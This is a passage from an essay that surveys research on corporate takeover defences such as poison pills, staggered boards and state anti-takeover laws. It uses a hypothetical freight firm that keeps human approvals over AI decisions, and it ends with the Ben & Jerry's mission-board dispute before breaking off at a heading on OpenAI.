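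Karpoff (2015), in *Do Takeover Defenses Deter Takeovers?*, describes how he, Robert Schonlau and Eric Wehrly tried to solve this problem. They used two standard scores, the G-index, which counts up to 24 defences and related rules, and the E-index, which counts six. In simple comparisons, neither score was significantly linked to a company's chance of being bought. They then predicted each company's score from its location and the period in which it first sold shares to the public, and tested whether the predicted scores were linked to takeovers. They reasoned that companies tend to adopt the defences that are popular when and where they list, and that this popularity has little to do with how attractive any one company is to bidders.

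With this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in the G-index reduced the probability of acquisition within five years by 8.1%, and the same rise in the E-index reduced it by 8.8%. The published version, *Do Takeover Defense Indices Measure Takeover Deterrence?* (Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly, 2017), reports the same contrast between raw and predicted scores. These estimates are causal if location and listing date affect takeovers only through defences, which no statistical test can fully establish.

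The scores also mix defences that work with rules that don't. Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly (2022) tested the 24 provisions separately and linked at most 11 of them to fewer takeovers. According to Karpoff and Wittry, only four passed the strictest tests:

- a requirement for more than a simple majority of votes to approve a merger
- unequal voting rights
- fair price rules, which restrict what a bidder may pay different shareholders
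- rules that let directors consider interests other than those of shareholders

That list does not include staggered boards. Golden parachutes were linked to more takeovers, presumably because they make losing a job less painful for the executives who negotiate the sale.

John and colleagues suggest why staggered boards look like a weak takeover defence on average. In their model, managers who feel safe run the company worse, which attracts bidders who expect to improve it. This attraction can cancel out the deterrent effect of a staggered board in ordinary years. It matters less during a merger wave, when a change in technology or regulation makes many companies in one industry worth buying and bidders can choose those without staggered boards.

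Their data on American companies from 1990 to 2016 fit this account. Outside merger waves, 6.8% of companies without a staggered board received a bid each year, compared with 6.1% of companies with one. During waves, the figures were 11.6% and 5.8%. At those rates, 31% of companies without a staggered board would receive at least one bid over a three-year wave, compared with 16% of companies with one.

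John and colleagues also used the dates when states passed laws confirming that poison pills were valid. After such a law, companies with staggered boards received fewer bids, mainly during merger waves, while the number of bids for other companies did not change. Companies did not choose when their state passed a law, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the simple comparison. It also supports the view that the pill and the staggered board work together as a defence.

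If AI made automated freight companies much more profitable, the freight industry might well have a merger wave of this kind. Bidders would probably start with companies whose whole board they could replace at one meeting. A staggered board could then protect Northgate's human approvals for some time, while most other freight companies were taken over and automated.

Some of the best causal evidence comes from close shareholder votes. A company where 51% of votes supported removing a defence is probably very similar to one where 49% did, so any later difference between them is likely to result from the vote. Karpoff and Wittry report that Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2020) used this method and found that successful proposals to remove defences significantly increased the likelihood of a takeover. Strictly, the result applies only to companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided. A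 company whose shareholders overwhelmingly support the board might attract few bidders with or without the defence.

### Does the poison pill make other defences irrelevant?

None of these studies can measure the pill's own effect, because the shadow pill means there is no comparison group of companies without one. For the same reason, Coates (2000) argued in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill* that the date on which a board formally adopts a pill is weak evidence of how exposed it was to a takeover before then.

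Catan and Kahan wrote in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) that nobody had ever acquired a company with a flip-in pill in place. The pill deters the bidder through dilution, as the Northgate example showed, but it also discourages the other shareholders from selling. Even if a bidder were willing to accept the dilution, the other shareholders would rather keep their shares and use their right to buy more at a discount. The board sets the terms, so it can always make the discount large enough. The older flip-over pill triggered the discount only if the bidder merged with the company. The financier James Goldsmith was therefore able to take over Crown Zellerbach, a paper company, in 1985 by buying a majority of its shares without a merger.

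Catan and Kahan mainly criticised a large body of research on state takeover laws. After 1982, American states passed a series of laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Delaware's 1988 law makes a bidder who buys control without the board's approval wait three years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Economists treated each new law as a natural experiment, comparing companies before and after their state acted, and much of the evidence on how protection changes a company's performance comes from these comparisons. Catan and Kahan replied that the laws changed almost nothing, because most boards could already use a stronger defence, the pill. In the few cases where a law protected a company that could not use a pill, the hostile bidder won anyway. When they corrected the methods of three of the published studies, the reported effects disappeared.

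The pill was less secure outside Delaware in the 1980s. Between 1986 and 1989, judges applying the laws of Colorado, Georgia, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Wisconsin ruled or strongly suggested that flip-in pills were invalid because they treat the bidder differently from other shareholders. Companies in those states could not be sure of having a usable shadow pill.

*Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) defends the research on state laws but concedes part of the criticism. It repeats earlier tests of seven outcomes, such as investment and cash holdings, while taking account of court rulings, other state laws and each company's own defences. For four of the seven, the kind of law that most researchers had studied no longer had a significant effect. Among companies with their own defences, it had no significant effect on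 any of the seven. This fits Catan and Kahan's claim that a new law adds little to the protection a board already has.

Karpoff and Wittry argue that other defences can still matter despite the shadow pill. In their later survey, they note that about 7% of large companies lack the blank-cheque preferred stock that boards commonly use to create a pill. They also doubt that courts will always uphold pills, and they note that directors face negative consequences for adopting them. If the other defences did nothing, they argue, it would be hard to explain why so many studies link them to company value and other outcomes.

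Baker, in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, later applied newer statistical methods to the state laws and found little evidence of a consistent effect. His result supports Catan and Kahan on the laws, but it doesn't show whether the pill is enough by itself, because he did not test staggered boards or dual-class shares. Cain, McKeon and Solomon, in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, studied 16 takeover laws between 1965 and 2013 and found that some, such as those protecting pills, were associated with more hostile activity, so the right to adopt a pill evidently does not deter bidders by itself.

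The two camps disagree less about staggered boards than they appear to. Karpoff and Wittry report that Coates, Catan and Kahan all accept that a staggered board adds to the protection a poison pill gives.

### Airgas and Twitter

Two well-known boards had both a poison pill and staggered terms but used them very differently. One was the board of Airgas. Air Products gave up its bid of $70 a share for the company after the court ruling of February 2011. Nearly five years later, the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, and it completed the purchase in May 2016. A shareholder who had received $70 in 2011 would have needed to earn about 14.5% a year to match that price, not counting the dividends Airgas paid in between.

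In the sample of 92 hostile bids, shareholders of companies that stayed independent did much worse on average than shareholders of companies that sold. Airgas, a favourite example for people who think boards should be able to refuse a bid, was not typical.

Twitter's board adopted a poison pill in April 2022 to keep Elon Musk from taking over the company. Ten days later, it agreed to sell to him at his original price of $54.20 a share. Musk tried to back out that summer, and within three months of adopting the pill, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did on 27 October.

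Karpoff and Wittry cite Twitter as an example of how defences can delay a bidder without making a takeover impossible. The case is weaker evidence about what a determined board could have done. Musk had won no board seats and the directors could have kept refusing, but they sold because they decided the price was good enough.

Both boards were arguing about price. Airgas's directors refused $70 because they thought the company was worth more, and the company later accepted $143. If Northgate's directors defend human approvals only because they think the approvals will make the shares more valuable, a high enough bid gives them a reason to stop. The two cases are little evidence of how a board would act if it wanted to keep a rule at any price, a position that ordinary directors of an investor-owned company would find hard to defend.

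### How rarely companies remove a defence

Boards seldom change their defences outside takeover battles. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2022), whose results Karpoff and Wittry summarise, followed companies for the first 15 years after they listed on a stock exchange. Companies added a defence in 4.7% of company-years, removed one in 1.3%, and changed nothing in 94%. If every company had the same 1.3% chance of removing a defence each year, about 18% would remove at least one over the 15 years.

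A defence can survive because nobody asks the board to remove it, so these figures do not prove that boards fought to keep their defences. Small shareholders have little reason to organise a campaign, since the organiser would bear the cost but share the benefit with every other shareholder. Johnson and colleagues found that companies were less likely to remove a defence where shareholders would have found it harder to act together.

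In an earlier study of shareholder votes, Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe found that companies that dropped one takeover defence after a successful proposal tended to add another. Counting only removals can therefore overstate how much protection boards have given up. Similarly, a board that stops formally approving freight contracts could keep some control by starting to approve the budget for the system that signs them.

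Staggered boards are the clearest case of boards giving up a defence on a large scale, but this happened only among big companies. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Thirty Years of Change*, used machine learning, text analysis and manual checks to identify staggered boards at nearly all American public companies from 1991 to 2020. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on a database limited to the S&P 1500, an index that adds medium-sized and smaller established companies to the large ones in the S&P 500.

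| Companies | With a staggered board, early 1990s | With a staggered board, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 60% | 12% |
| S&P 1500 | 58% | 31% |
| Outside the S&P 1500 | 42% | 52% |

The use of staggered boards varies with a company's age as well as its size. In the 1990s, older companies were only slightly less likely than young ones to have a staggered board. Between 2011 and 2020, 73% of the youngest companies had one, compared with 33% of the oldest. New companies were adopting the defence more often than before and then giving it up sooner. Young companies also spend more than they used to on research and other projects that outsiders find hard to value. Guernsey and colleagues think this partly explains the change, because it gives these companies more reason to want protection from a bidder who misjudges them.

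### Who persuades boards to give up

Shareholders have obtained most of this change without any power to order it. Bebchuk and colleagues describe shareholder proposals to end staggered terms as non-binding requests. John and colleagues report that such proposals have made up more than a third of all governance proposals since 1997. A board that resists a hostile bidder for two years may still give way to its own shareholders, whose votes its directors need at the next election.

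In the early 2010s, the Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School made such requests systematically by helping large investors submit proposals to companies with staggered boards. Lucian Bebchuk, who led the study of hostile bids, directed the project. Guernsey and colleagues note that the steep fall in staggered boards among S&P 500 companies coincided with its campaign. Johnson and colleagues found that being targeted by the project was among the factors that most increased a company's likelihood of dropping a defence. But the project chose its targets, so some of them may have been more willing than others to do so.

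Index funds changed the outcome of such votes. An index fund holds every company in a stock market index, so its managers cannot sell a company's shares when they disapprove of its board. They can only vote or complain. Guernsey and colleagues found that these funds own more of a company as it ages, and that this pattern has become stronger over time. In the 2010s, companies also began to drop staggered boards after they joined the S&P 1500. The researchers compared those companies with similar ones that did not join, which makes coincidence less likely. But joining an index brings more attention from analysts, activists and voting advisers as well as more index-fund owners, so the comparison cannot show which of these led boards to drop the defence.

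Index funds rarely campaign for changes at a company, but activist hedge funds do. An activist fund buys a small stake, demands a change in how the company operates and threatens to nominate its own directors if the board refuses. Johnson and colleagues found that having a hedge fund as an investor was another of the strongest predictors that a company would remove a defence. Karpoff and Wittry cite research that describes this activism as a cheaper alternative to a full battle for control, so a board can face a serious challenge from an investor who doesn't intend to buy the company.

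Cleary Gottlieb (2018), a law firm that advises companies on takeovers, argues that large long-term investors own too many companies and employ too few people to fight entrenched boards themselves, so the end of staggered boards gave power only to activists. That may understate the long-term investors' role, since an activist with 3% of the shares cannot get its candidates elected without their votes. But activists do choose what to campaign about. An activist who thought Northgate's human approvals were wasteful could put the issue to a vote, and the index funds would have to take a side on a question they might never have raised.

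Guernsey and colleagues warn that they cannot establish what caused the decline in staggered boards. Index-fund ownership, activism, corporate scandals and the cost of information all changed over the same thirty years. The counts of companies with staggered boards are much more reliable than any explanation for the decline.

### What directors risk by adopting a pill

The shadow pill costs a company almost nothing to keep, but directors who use it may harm their own careers. Karpoff and Wittry report that Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry (2022) found worse career outcomes for directors who adopted pills. Dimensional Fund Advisors, a large investment manager, said in 2020 that it intended to vote against every director who adopted a pill without first getting shareholders' approval. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, generally recommends against new defences.

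These penalties could explain part of the fall in the number of pills in force, although boards may also have stopped adopting them early because they know they can do so later. The two explanations imply different responses to a bid. A board that was only waiting will adopt a pill at once, whereas directors who fear for their careers may hesitate, or adopt one for a short time to negotiate a better price.

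Boards were still willing to use pills in 2020. Karpoff and Wittry cite Eldar and Wittry (2021), who show that pills became more popular during the COVID pandemic, often with lower triggers and earlier expiry dates. Many recent pills are aimed at activists instead of bidders. Some treat funds that act together as a single investor, so a group of activists can trigger the pill even if each holds only a small stake.

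A board can bring back a lapsed poison pill in a day, but it needs shareholders' consent to restore staggered terms, and they rarely give it. Many large companies can therefore still adopt a pill but no longer have the staggered terms that made it last.

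## What protection from takeover does to a company's performance

A board that has blocked every bidder must still run the company well enough to keep its customers. If protected boards run their companies worse, Northgate's directors could keep their seats and their human approvals but still lose the business. Researchers have looked for this effect since the 1980s and still disagree about whether protection helps or harms the average company.

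Many studies measure a company's value with Tobin's Q, which is its market value divided by the book value of its assets. If investors value Northgate at $1,000 and its accounts list $800 of depots, trucks and other assets, its Q is 1.25. A high Q suggests that investors expect managers to use the company's assets productively. But share prices also reflect the chance that a buyer will pay a premium for the company, so a takeover defence could lower Q even if it didn't change how the company works.

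### Companies with and without staggered boards

According to *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, by Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, Bebchuk and Cohen reported in 2005 that companies with staggered boards had a Q roughly 17% lower than others. The gap appeared where the company's charter set the staggered terms. Bebchuk and Cohen found no significant difference in value where the bylaws set the terms, which let shareholders abolish them without the board's consent. This suggests that the protection, rather than the three-year terms, accounted for the gap. But Bates, Becher and Lemmon estimated that removing the deterrent effect of staggered boards on bids would raise a company's value by only 1.1%, so lost takeover premiums can explain little of the 17% gap.

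Cremers, Litov and Sepe reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. They followed companies from 1978 to 2015 and found that a company's Q tended to rise after it adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. Cremers and Sepe add in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the pattern was stronger at innovative companies and at those with a large customer or a strategic alliance. Comparing a company with its own past rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation, but something else may have changed in the same year as the board.

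Amihud and colleagues tested both results on up to 2,961 companies between 1990 and 2013. Using Bebchuk and Cohen's own variables, they found that companies with staggered boards had a Q about 2.3% lower than other companies. When they also took account of sales growth, profit margins, debt and several other characteristics, the difference shrank to 1.5% and could have been due to chance. The difference practically disappeared when they added five other governance provisions, such as golden parachutes.

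They think the earlier result confused cause and effect. Companies with slow growth, thin margins and poor past share returns were more likely to have a staggered board, perhaps because their managers feared a cheap bid. The positive result did not hold up either. It depended on a company's unmeasured characteristics staying the same for 23 years, which is doubtful. When Amihud and colleagues split the period in two, the effect was insignificant in both halves.

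The 1.5% estimate is statistically insignificant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% lower to 0.5% higher, so the data allow for moderate harm. Controlling for some of the added variables may also hide harm. If protected managers let profit margins slip, comparing only companies with equal margins leaves out part of the managers' effect on performance.

### Court rulings and laws that changed protection

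Courts and legislatures can change a company's protection from takeover regardless of what the company chooses. Cohen and Wang (2013) studied such a change in the Airgas litigation. In October 2010, a Delaware trial judge upheld a bylaw on Airgas's annual meeting, which weakened staggered boards at other Delaware companies too, until the state's Supreme Court struck the bylaw down several weeks later. Cohen and Wang concluded from share prices around the two rulings that investors thought staggered boards lowered the value of the affected companies. Amihud and Stoyanov later found that the result lost statistical significance in some versions of the test, and Cohen and Wang defended it. Even if the result holds, investors may have been worried only about missing a takeover premium.

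Evidence from Massachusetts favours protection. In 1990 the state made staggered boards the default for companies incorporated there and made it difficult to opt out. Daines, Li and Wang (2021) found that the companies' value, research spending, patents and profitability then rose, mainly at innovative companies. Cremers and Sepe report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Massachusetts companies gained more value than companies of similar size in the same industries elsewhere. But both tests depend on one law in one state. Massachusetts had many technology companies in 1990, and technology companies did very well over the following decade. Matching companies by size and industry may not remove that advantage completely.

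Cremers, Litov and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, using laws that states passed between 1992 and 2012 to confirm that poison pills are valid. Q rose by 4 to 5% at companies incorporated in these states, compared with similar companies elsewhere. The gap opened only after the laws passed and levelled off after about five years. It was largest at companies with a lot of research or other intangible assets, and innovation also increased.

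The laws led likely takeover targets to adopt more pills, while unlikely targets adopted fewer, presumably because they were now surer that a pill adopted in an emergency would hold. Companies with a pill in force had a lower Q on average, but Cremers and colleagues attribute this to struggling companies adopting pills.

They considered two reasons why a more secure poison pill might raise a company's value. It may let managers commit to long projects that outsiders undervalue, as in Stein's model, and reassure customers and suppliers that a new owner will not abandon those projects. It may also help the board bargain with a bidder for a higher price. They found good support for the first explanation and only marginal support for the second.

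The pill laws of 1986 to 1990, however, had no significant effect on Q, share returns or return on assets. Cremers and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the pill in the Delaware courts during those years. The later result is also hard to reconcile with the shadow pill. If Catan and Kahan are right that almost every board could already adopt a valid pill by 1992, a law confirming this right should hardly have made companies 4% more valuable.

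### Young companies and old ones

In both the Massachusetts study and the pill study, the benefits were largest at innovative companies, many of which are young. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi found that takeover defences are associated with higher value at young companies and lower value at old ones.

A young company often depends on partners who must invest before they can be sure of its future. A shipper might rebuild its warehouse around Northgate's services if it expects the present board to stay, but not if a buyer could cancel the arrangement next year. Takeover defences make the board's promise to keep the arrangement more believable. That promise matters less once the warehouse is built and the relationship is secure, but there is still a risk that managers protected from takeover will stop trying.

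If companies dropped their defences at that point, old companies would not suffer. But they rarely do, so many keep protection long after it stops being useful. This pattern could also explain why researchers who average over companies of all ages find so little effect. If protection adds 5% to the value of half the companies and takes 5% from the rest, the average effect is zero.

The link between staggered boards and value seems to have faded over time. Amihud and colleagues found it especially weak in the second half of their study period, which ended in 2013. They suggest that investors learned that staggered boards were harmless on average, or that other forms of governance made them less important. The companies that staggered boards harmed most may also have been the ones that gave them up. Of the 129 large companies that the Shareholder Rights Project targeted, 121 dropped their staggered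 boards.

Researchers also disagree about what happened to those companies. Cremers and Sepe reported that the project's targets lost value between 2012 and 2014. Bebchuk and Cohen replied that the same results, read correctly, gave some evidence that dropping the staggered board had helped.

### What shielded managers did with their freedom

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) looks inside companies to see what managers do when they feel safe. Tobin's Q shows little of this. The paper uses the business combination laws that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Like Delaware's, these laws impose a waiting period, of up to five years in some states, on bidders without the board's approval. Many bidders in the 1980s borrowed heavily and planned to repay the loans by selling parts of the target, so the delay made their bids hard to finance.

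A company follows the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, even if its factories are elsewhere. This let Bertrand and Mullainathan separate the effect of a law from the effect of local conditions. For example, one factory in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware, and another to a company incorporated in California. A recession in New York hurts both, but the Delaware law of 1988 protects only the first factory's managers. If wages then rise faster at the first factory than at the second, the law is a plausible cause.

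They combined census records with company accounts for about 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995. To measure productivity, they predicted each factory's output from its wages, capital and materials, then ranked the factories in each industry by how far their actual output was above or below the prediction.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers' hourly wage | $7.60 | up 1.3% |
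| White-collar wages in head offices and similar sites | not given | up about 4% |
| White-collar staff at those sites | not given | up about 9 to 12% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a factory in a year | 9% | down 2.5 points |
| Chance that a factory is new to the company in a year | 6.5% | down 1.9 points |
| Factory's productivity rank in its industry | not given | down 1.3 percentiles |
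| Return on capital | 21% | down 0.8 points |

Managers protected from takeover opened and bought fewer factories, but they also closed and sold fewer, so their companies stayed about the same size. Economists had often assumed that managers left to themselves would build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded instead that the typical manager wants a quiet life, an idea they trace to the economist John Hicks. Closing a factory means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one means finding a good project and learning a new business. The higher wages at these companies may also have been a way to avoid conflict with workers.

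The results also count against Stein's theory that takeover threats make managers short-sighted. If managers had been neglecting good long-term investments because of the threat, productivity should have risen once the laws removed it. Instead, productivity fell by 1.8 percentiles in the first year after a law and by 2.2 percentiles from the second year on, so the early drop doesn't look like a temporary effect of investments that soon raised productivity.

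Some of the findings are stronger than others. The fall in productivity remained when Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Delaware, where 45% of the companies were incorporated, and when they compared only states that passed a law at some point. When they allowed large and small factories to follow different paths over time, the fall in return on capital shrank to 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. In the year before a law passed, the companies it would soon protect were adding factories unusually often, so something besides the law may have been changing at those companies.

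Replacing Northgate's committee with an AI system would involve the kind of conflict that these managers avoided. A well-protected Northgate might therefore keep its human approvals for years, even if no one on the board believed in them. Managers who avoid hard decisions will leave a committee in place whether or not it is useful. The study also suggests that head-office staff, who would do much of the approving, gain more than factory workers when managers feel safe.

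Protection from takeover reduced companies' performance modestly. If two equally large companies reinvested all their profits and one earned 0.8 percentage points less on its capital each year, that company's share of their combined business would take about 275 years to fall from 50% to 10%.

### Whether competition does the work of takeovers

Most of the manufacturers that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied also faced competitors, and some faced many more than others. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, used the same state laws to test whether the amount of competition made a difference. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of the companies in an industry. A higher index means less competition. For example, ten companies with 10% of sales each give an index of 0.1, and two with half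 each give 0.5.

After an anti-takeover law passed, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition but did not change significantly in competitive ones. Wages, overheads and input costs rose only where competition was weak, which fits the idea that managers protected from takeover choose a quiet life. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices fell significantly only in industries with little competition, so investors seem to have expected this.

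*Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, a second study by Giroud and Mueller, compared companies with weak and strong shareholder rights. Those with weak rights had lower share returns, value and labour productivity, but again only in industries with little competition. In those industries, they also made more acquisitions that destroyed value, which looks more like managers building empires than seeking a quiet life.

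These results can be read in two ways, with different implications for a board that wants to keep human approvals. The first is that competition may leave a protected board no slack. Managers in a crowded industry who overpay for fuel have to raise prices and lose customers, so they watch their costs whether or not a bidder could replace them. On this reading, takeover defences would give Northgate's directors very little extra freedom in a crowded freight market, because they would still have to match Southline.

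Alternatively, protection may be harmless in competitive industries. Bidders may rarely have threatened companies there, so the laws removed a danger managers had hardly noticed. Or those managers may have had other reasons to work hard, such as ambition or large shareholdings. If so, the lack of an effect doesn't show how severely customers would punish a board that adopted a costly rule.

Both readings imply that average performance in competitive industries stays the same, so comparing averages cannot show which is right. A better test would follow protected companies in competitive industries that took on an extra cost anyway, and see how long they lasted. The rise in costs in concentrated industries favours the first reading, since managers there relaxed under the same laws. But concentrated industries also differ from competitive ones in other ways, such as how easily new companies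 can enter.

Human approval also differs from ordinary slack. Managers who have been overpaying for fuel can stop when customers begin to leave, and nobody will object. A board that has promised to keep people in charge of decisions can cut the cost of human approval only by breaking that promise. So even if competition keeps most protected companies efficient without much conflict, it could force such a board to either break its promise or lose customers.

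Northgate would face less pressure from customers in a market with few competitors. But Giroud and Mueller found in their second study that activist hedge funds were more likely to target weakly governed companies in these industries. Investors have more to gain from putting pressure on a board when customers put little on it.

### Doubts about the state-law studies

Both the quiet-life result and the competition result depend on the assumption that business combination laws made managers noticeably safer. Bertrand and Mullainathan defended this assumption with research showing that share prices fell about 0.5% on average at companies the laws covered. Investors apparently thought the laws gave managers some protection beyond what poison pills and staggered boards provided. The evidence on takeovers was mixed. One study they cite found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states that passed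 antitakeover laws, while another found little effect.

Catan and Kahan object that a board with a poison pill gains nothing from an antitakeover law. Their objection gained some support from Karpoff and Wittry (2018), whose tests in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. Baker (2025) repeated the main tests in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. In the simplest version, return on assets was 1.7 percentage points lower at companies covered by a business combination law. When Baker adjusted for other takeover laws and court rulings, the difference was 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. Baker adds that the change from 1.7 to 0.8 could itself be due to chance, so the legal setting may matter less than Karpoff and Wittry think.

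Results for debt are even less stable. An early study by Garvey and Hanka found that protected companies borrowed substantially less, but in Karpoff and Wittry's data they borrowed more, by about 2% of their assets. That increase halved when Baker corrected the records of where companies were incorporated.

One reason for such contradictions may be that so many researchers have used the same laws. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 such papers. If each had tested a single outcome that the laws did not affect, about four would have reported a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Most papers test several outcomes, and journals prefer positive results. Delaware is a further problem because more than half of American public companies are incorporated there. Anything else that happened to them after 1988 can look like an effect of the law, and the usual margins of error become unreliable.

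Baker focuses on a flaw in the standard statistical method. Suppose one state passes a law in 1985, another passes the same law in 1988, and companies under the law drop one place in the productivity ranking every year. After 1988, companies in both states drop at the same rate, so a researcher who compares the second state with the first sees no difference and concludes that the 1988 law did nothing. The standard method mixes such comparisons with sound comparisons against companies that no law yet covered.

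In this example the flaw hides real harm. Bertrand and Mullainathan found effects that grew over time, so their estimates may be too small for the same reason. When a law's effects differ between states or fade, the error can go the other way. Baker found little consistent effect once he used methods that leave out the bad comparisons. The gap between protected and unprotected companies had often opened at the wrong time for the law to have caused it.

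He did not retest the factory records behind the quiet-life study or compare competitive industries with concentrated ones. Those findings could still be right, but if the laws barely changed the average company's return on assets, any fall in concentrated industries was probably small or confined to few companies. It remains plausible that managers protected from takeover avoid hard decisions, but the evidence is weaker than dozens of published papers would suggest.

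### How slowly markets remove badly run companies

Badly run companies are surprisingly common in competitive markets, though they should be scarce if competition disciplines protected boards. In a 2011 review of the research, Chad Syverson reported that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The gaps in China and India are larger. Measurement error and price differences explain some of this, but economists have found wide gaps in nearly every industry they have examined.

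Individual factories move up and down in productivity. In the studies Syverson reviewed, 60 to 80% of a factory's productivity advantage or disadvantage typically remained a year later. If it kept shrinking at that rate, 8 to 33% would remain after five years. Much of the adjustment therefore happens at factories that stay open, as they improve, decline or recover from a bad year.

Differences in management explain part of the gap. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) uses a survey, run with the US Census Bureau, of management at 35,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. Management practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending, information technology or workers' skills. Yet 40% of the variation in management was between factories within the same company. If companies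 often fail to copy good practices from their own factories, Northgate might take longer than expected to copy Southline's, even if its board had no objection. Bloom and colleagues also found that good practices spread between companies, since factories' management improved when a very large new plant opened nearby.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures also suggest that profit only weakly determines which factories survive. The companies they studied closed or sold about 9% of their factories each year. A factory whose return on capital was 33 percentage points (one standard deviation) below that of the same company's other factories was only about 0.13 percentage points more likely to be closed or sold in a given year. Size mattered far more, with a factory that had twice as many workers being about 2.9 percentage points less likely to go. One year's profit is a noisy measure of how good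 a factory is, and managers were choosing among their own factories, so competition between companies may be harsher. Even so, a high rate of closures and sales evidently doesn't mean that the least profitable factories are the ones that go.

Good management can also spread when well-run companies buy factories from others. Sadun, Schuh and colleagues (2025), in *Management and Firm Dynamism*, found that better-managed companies open, close, buy and sell more factories, and that they improve the ones they buy. Managers shielded by the state laws apparently opened, closed, bought and sold fewer. Takeover defences cannot prevent rivals from expanding in these ways. Southline could open its own depots without taking over Northgate, or buy depots from smaller companies and install its AI system in them.

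An oversight penalty of 10 or 20% would be well within the differences that have persisted in manufacturing industries for decades. The penalty from AI could be much larger than that, and competition for freight contracts may also leave less room for inefficiency than competition between factories. Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can carry only a short distance before it sets, found fewer very inefficient plants in areas where customers were close together and could easily switch supplier. A shipper who can get quotes from every freight company in the country within minutes can switch even more easily.

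## Bodies set up to overrule investors at Ben &amp; Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic

Takeover defences can delay investors for years, but an ordinary board still answers to them in the end and must persuade them that any costly rule it keeps is worth the money. A few companies have given power to people whom investors did not choose and who may put a social mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people mission guardians. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

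Northgate's directors would be in a similar position if they kept human approvals on principle, whatever the cost. The events at the three companies are the closest evidence of how long the directors might last.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through high-vote shares when it went public. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep a separate board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed.

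The agreement made this board primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and it decided where the company's charitable donations went. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and the choice of chief executive, so every employee ultimately reported to someone it had appointed.

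For twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board later said that it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever then kept the factory open. If that is accurate, the board once changed a major business decision without a public fight.

The public fight began in July 2021, when the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors objected to sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter argue that the company could end those sales only by leaving Israel altogether. Unilever opposed the decision, and the chief executive it had appointed added to the announcement a promise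 that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors did not control the company's website, so they sent NBC a statement disowning the promise.

At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotting Israel. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it had just published disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Two months later the chief executive announced his retirement.

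By then Unilever had overridden the board. Zinger had sued over his licence, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the business in Israel and the territories, along with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Before the board acted, he had a licence that would expire at the end of 2022. The board could veto a licence, but as owner he no longer needed one and could sell the ice cream for as long as he liked.

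An owner could get around Northgate's approval committee in much the same way. If the committee must approve every contract Northgate signs, the owner could transfer the trucks and customers to a new company with no committee.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It then rejected her choices, which led to another lawsuit in 2024. In 2025 Unilever cut off about $5 million a year in funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and accused the foundation's trustees of resisting an audit.

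In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that no independent director could serve more than nine years, counting years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. It also told the directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independents resigned instead. Within two months of the spin-off, only the owner's two appointees were left. Magnum has said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose the other independent directors. In early 2026 the former directors went to court to challenge Magnum's right to make these changes, which remains in dispute.

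### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

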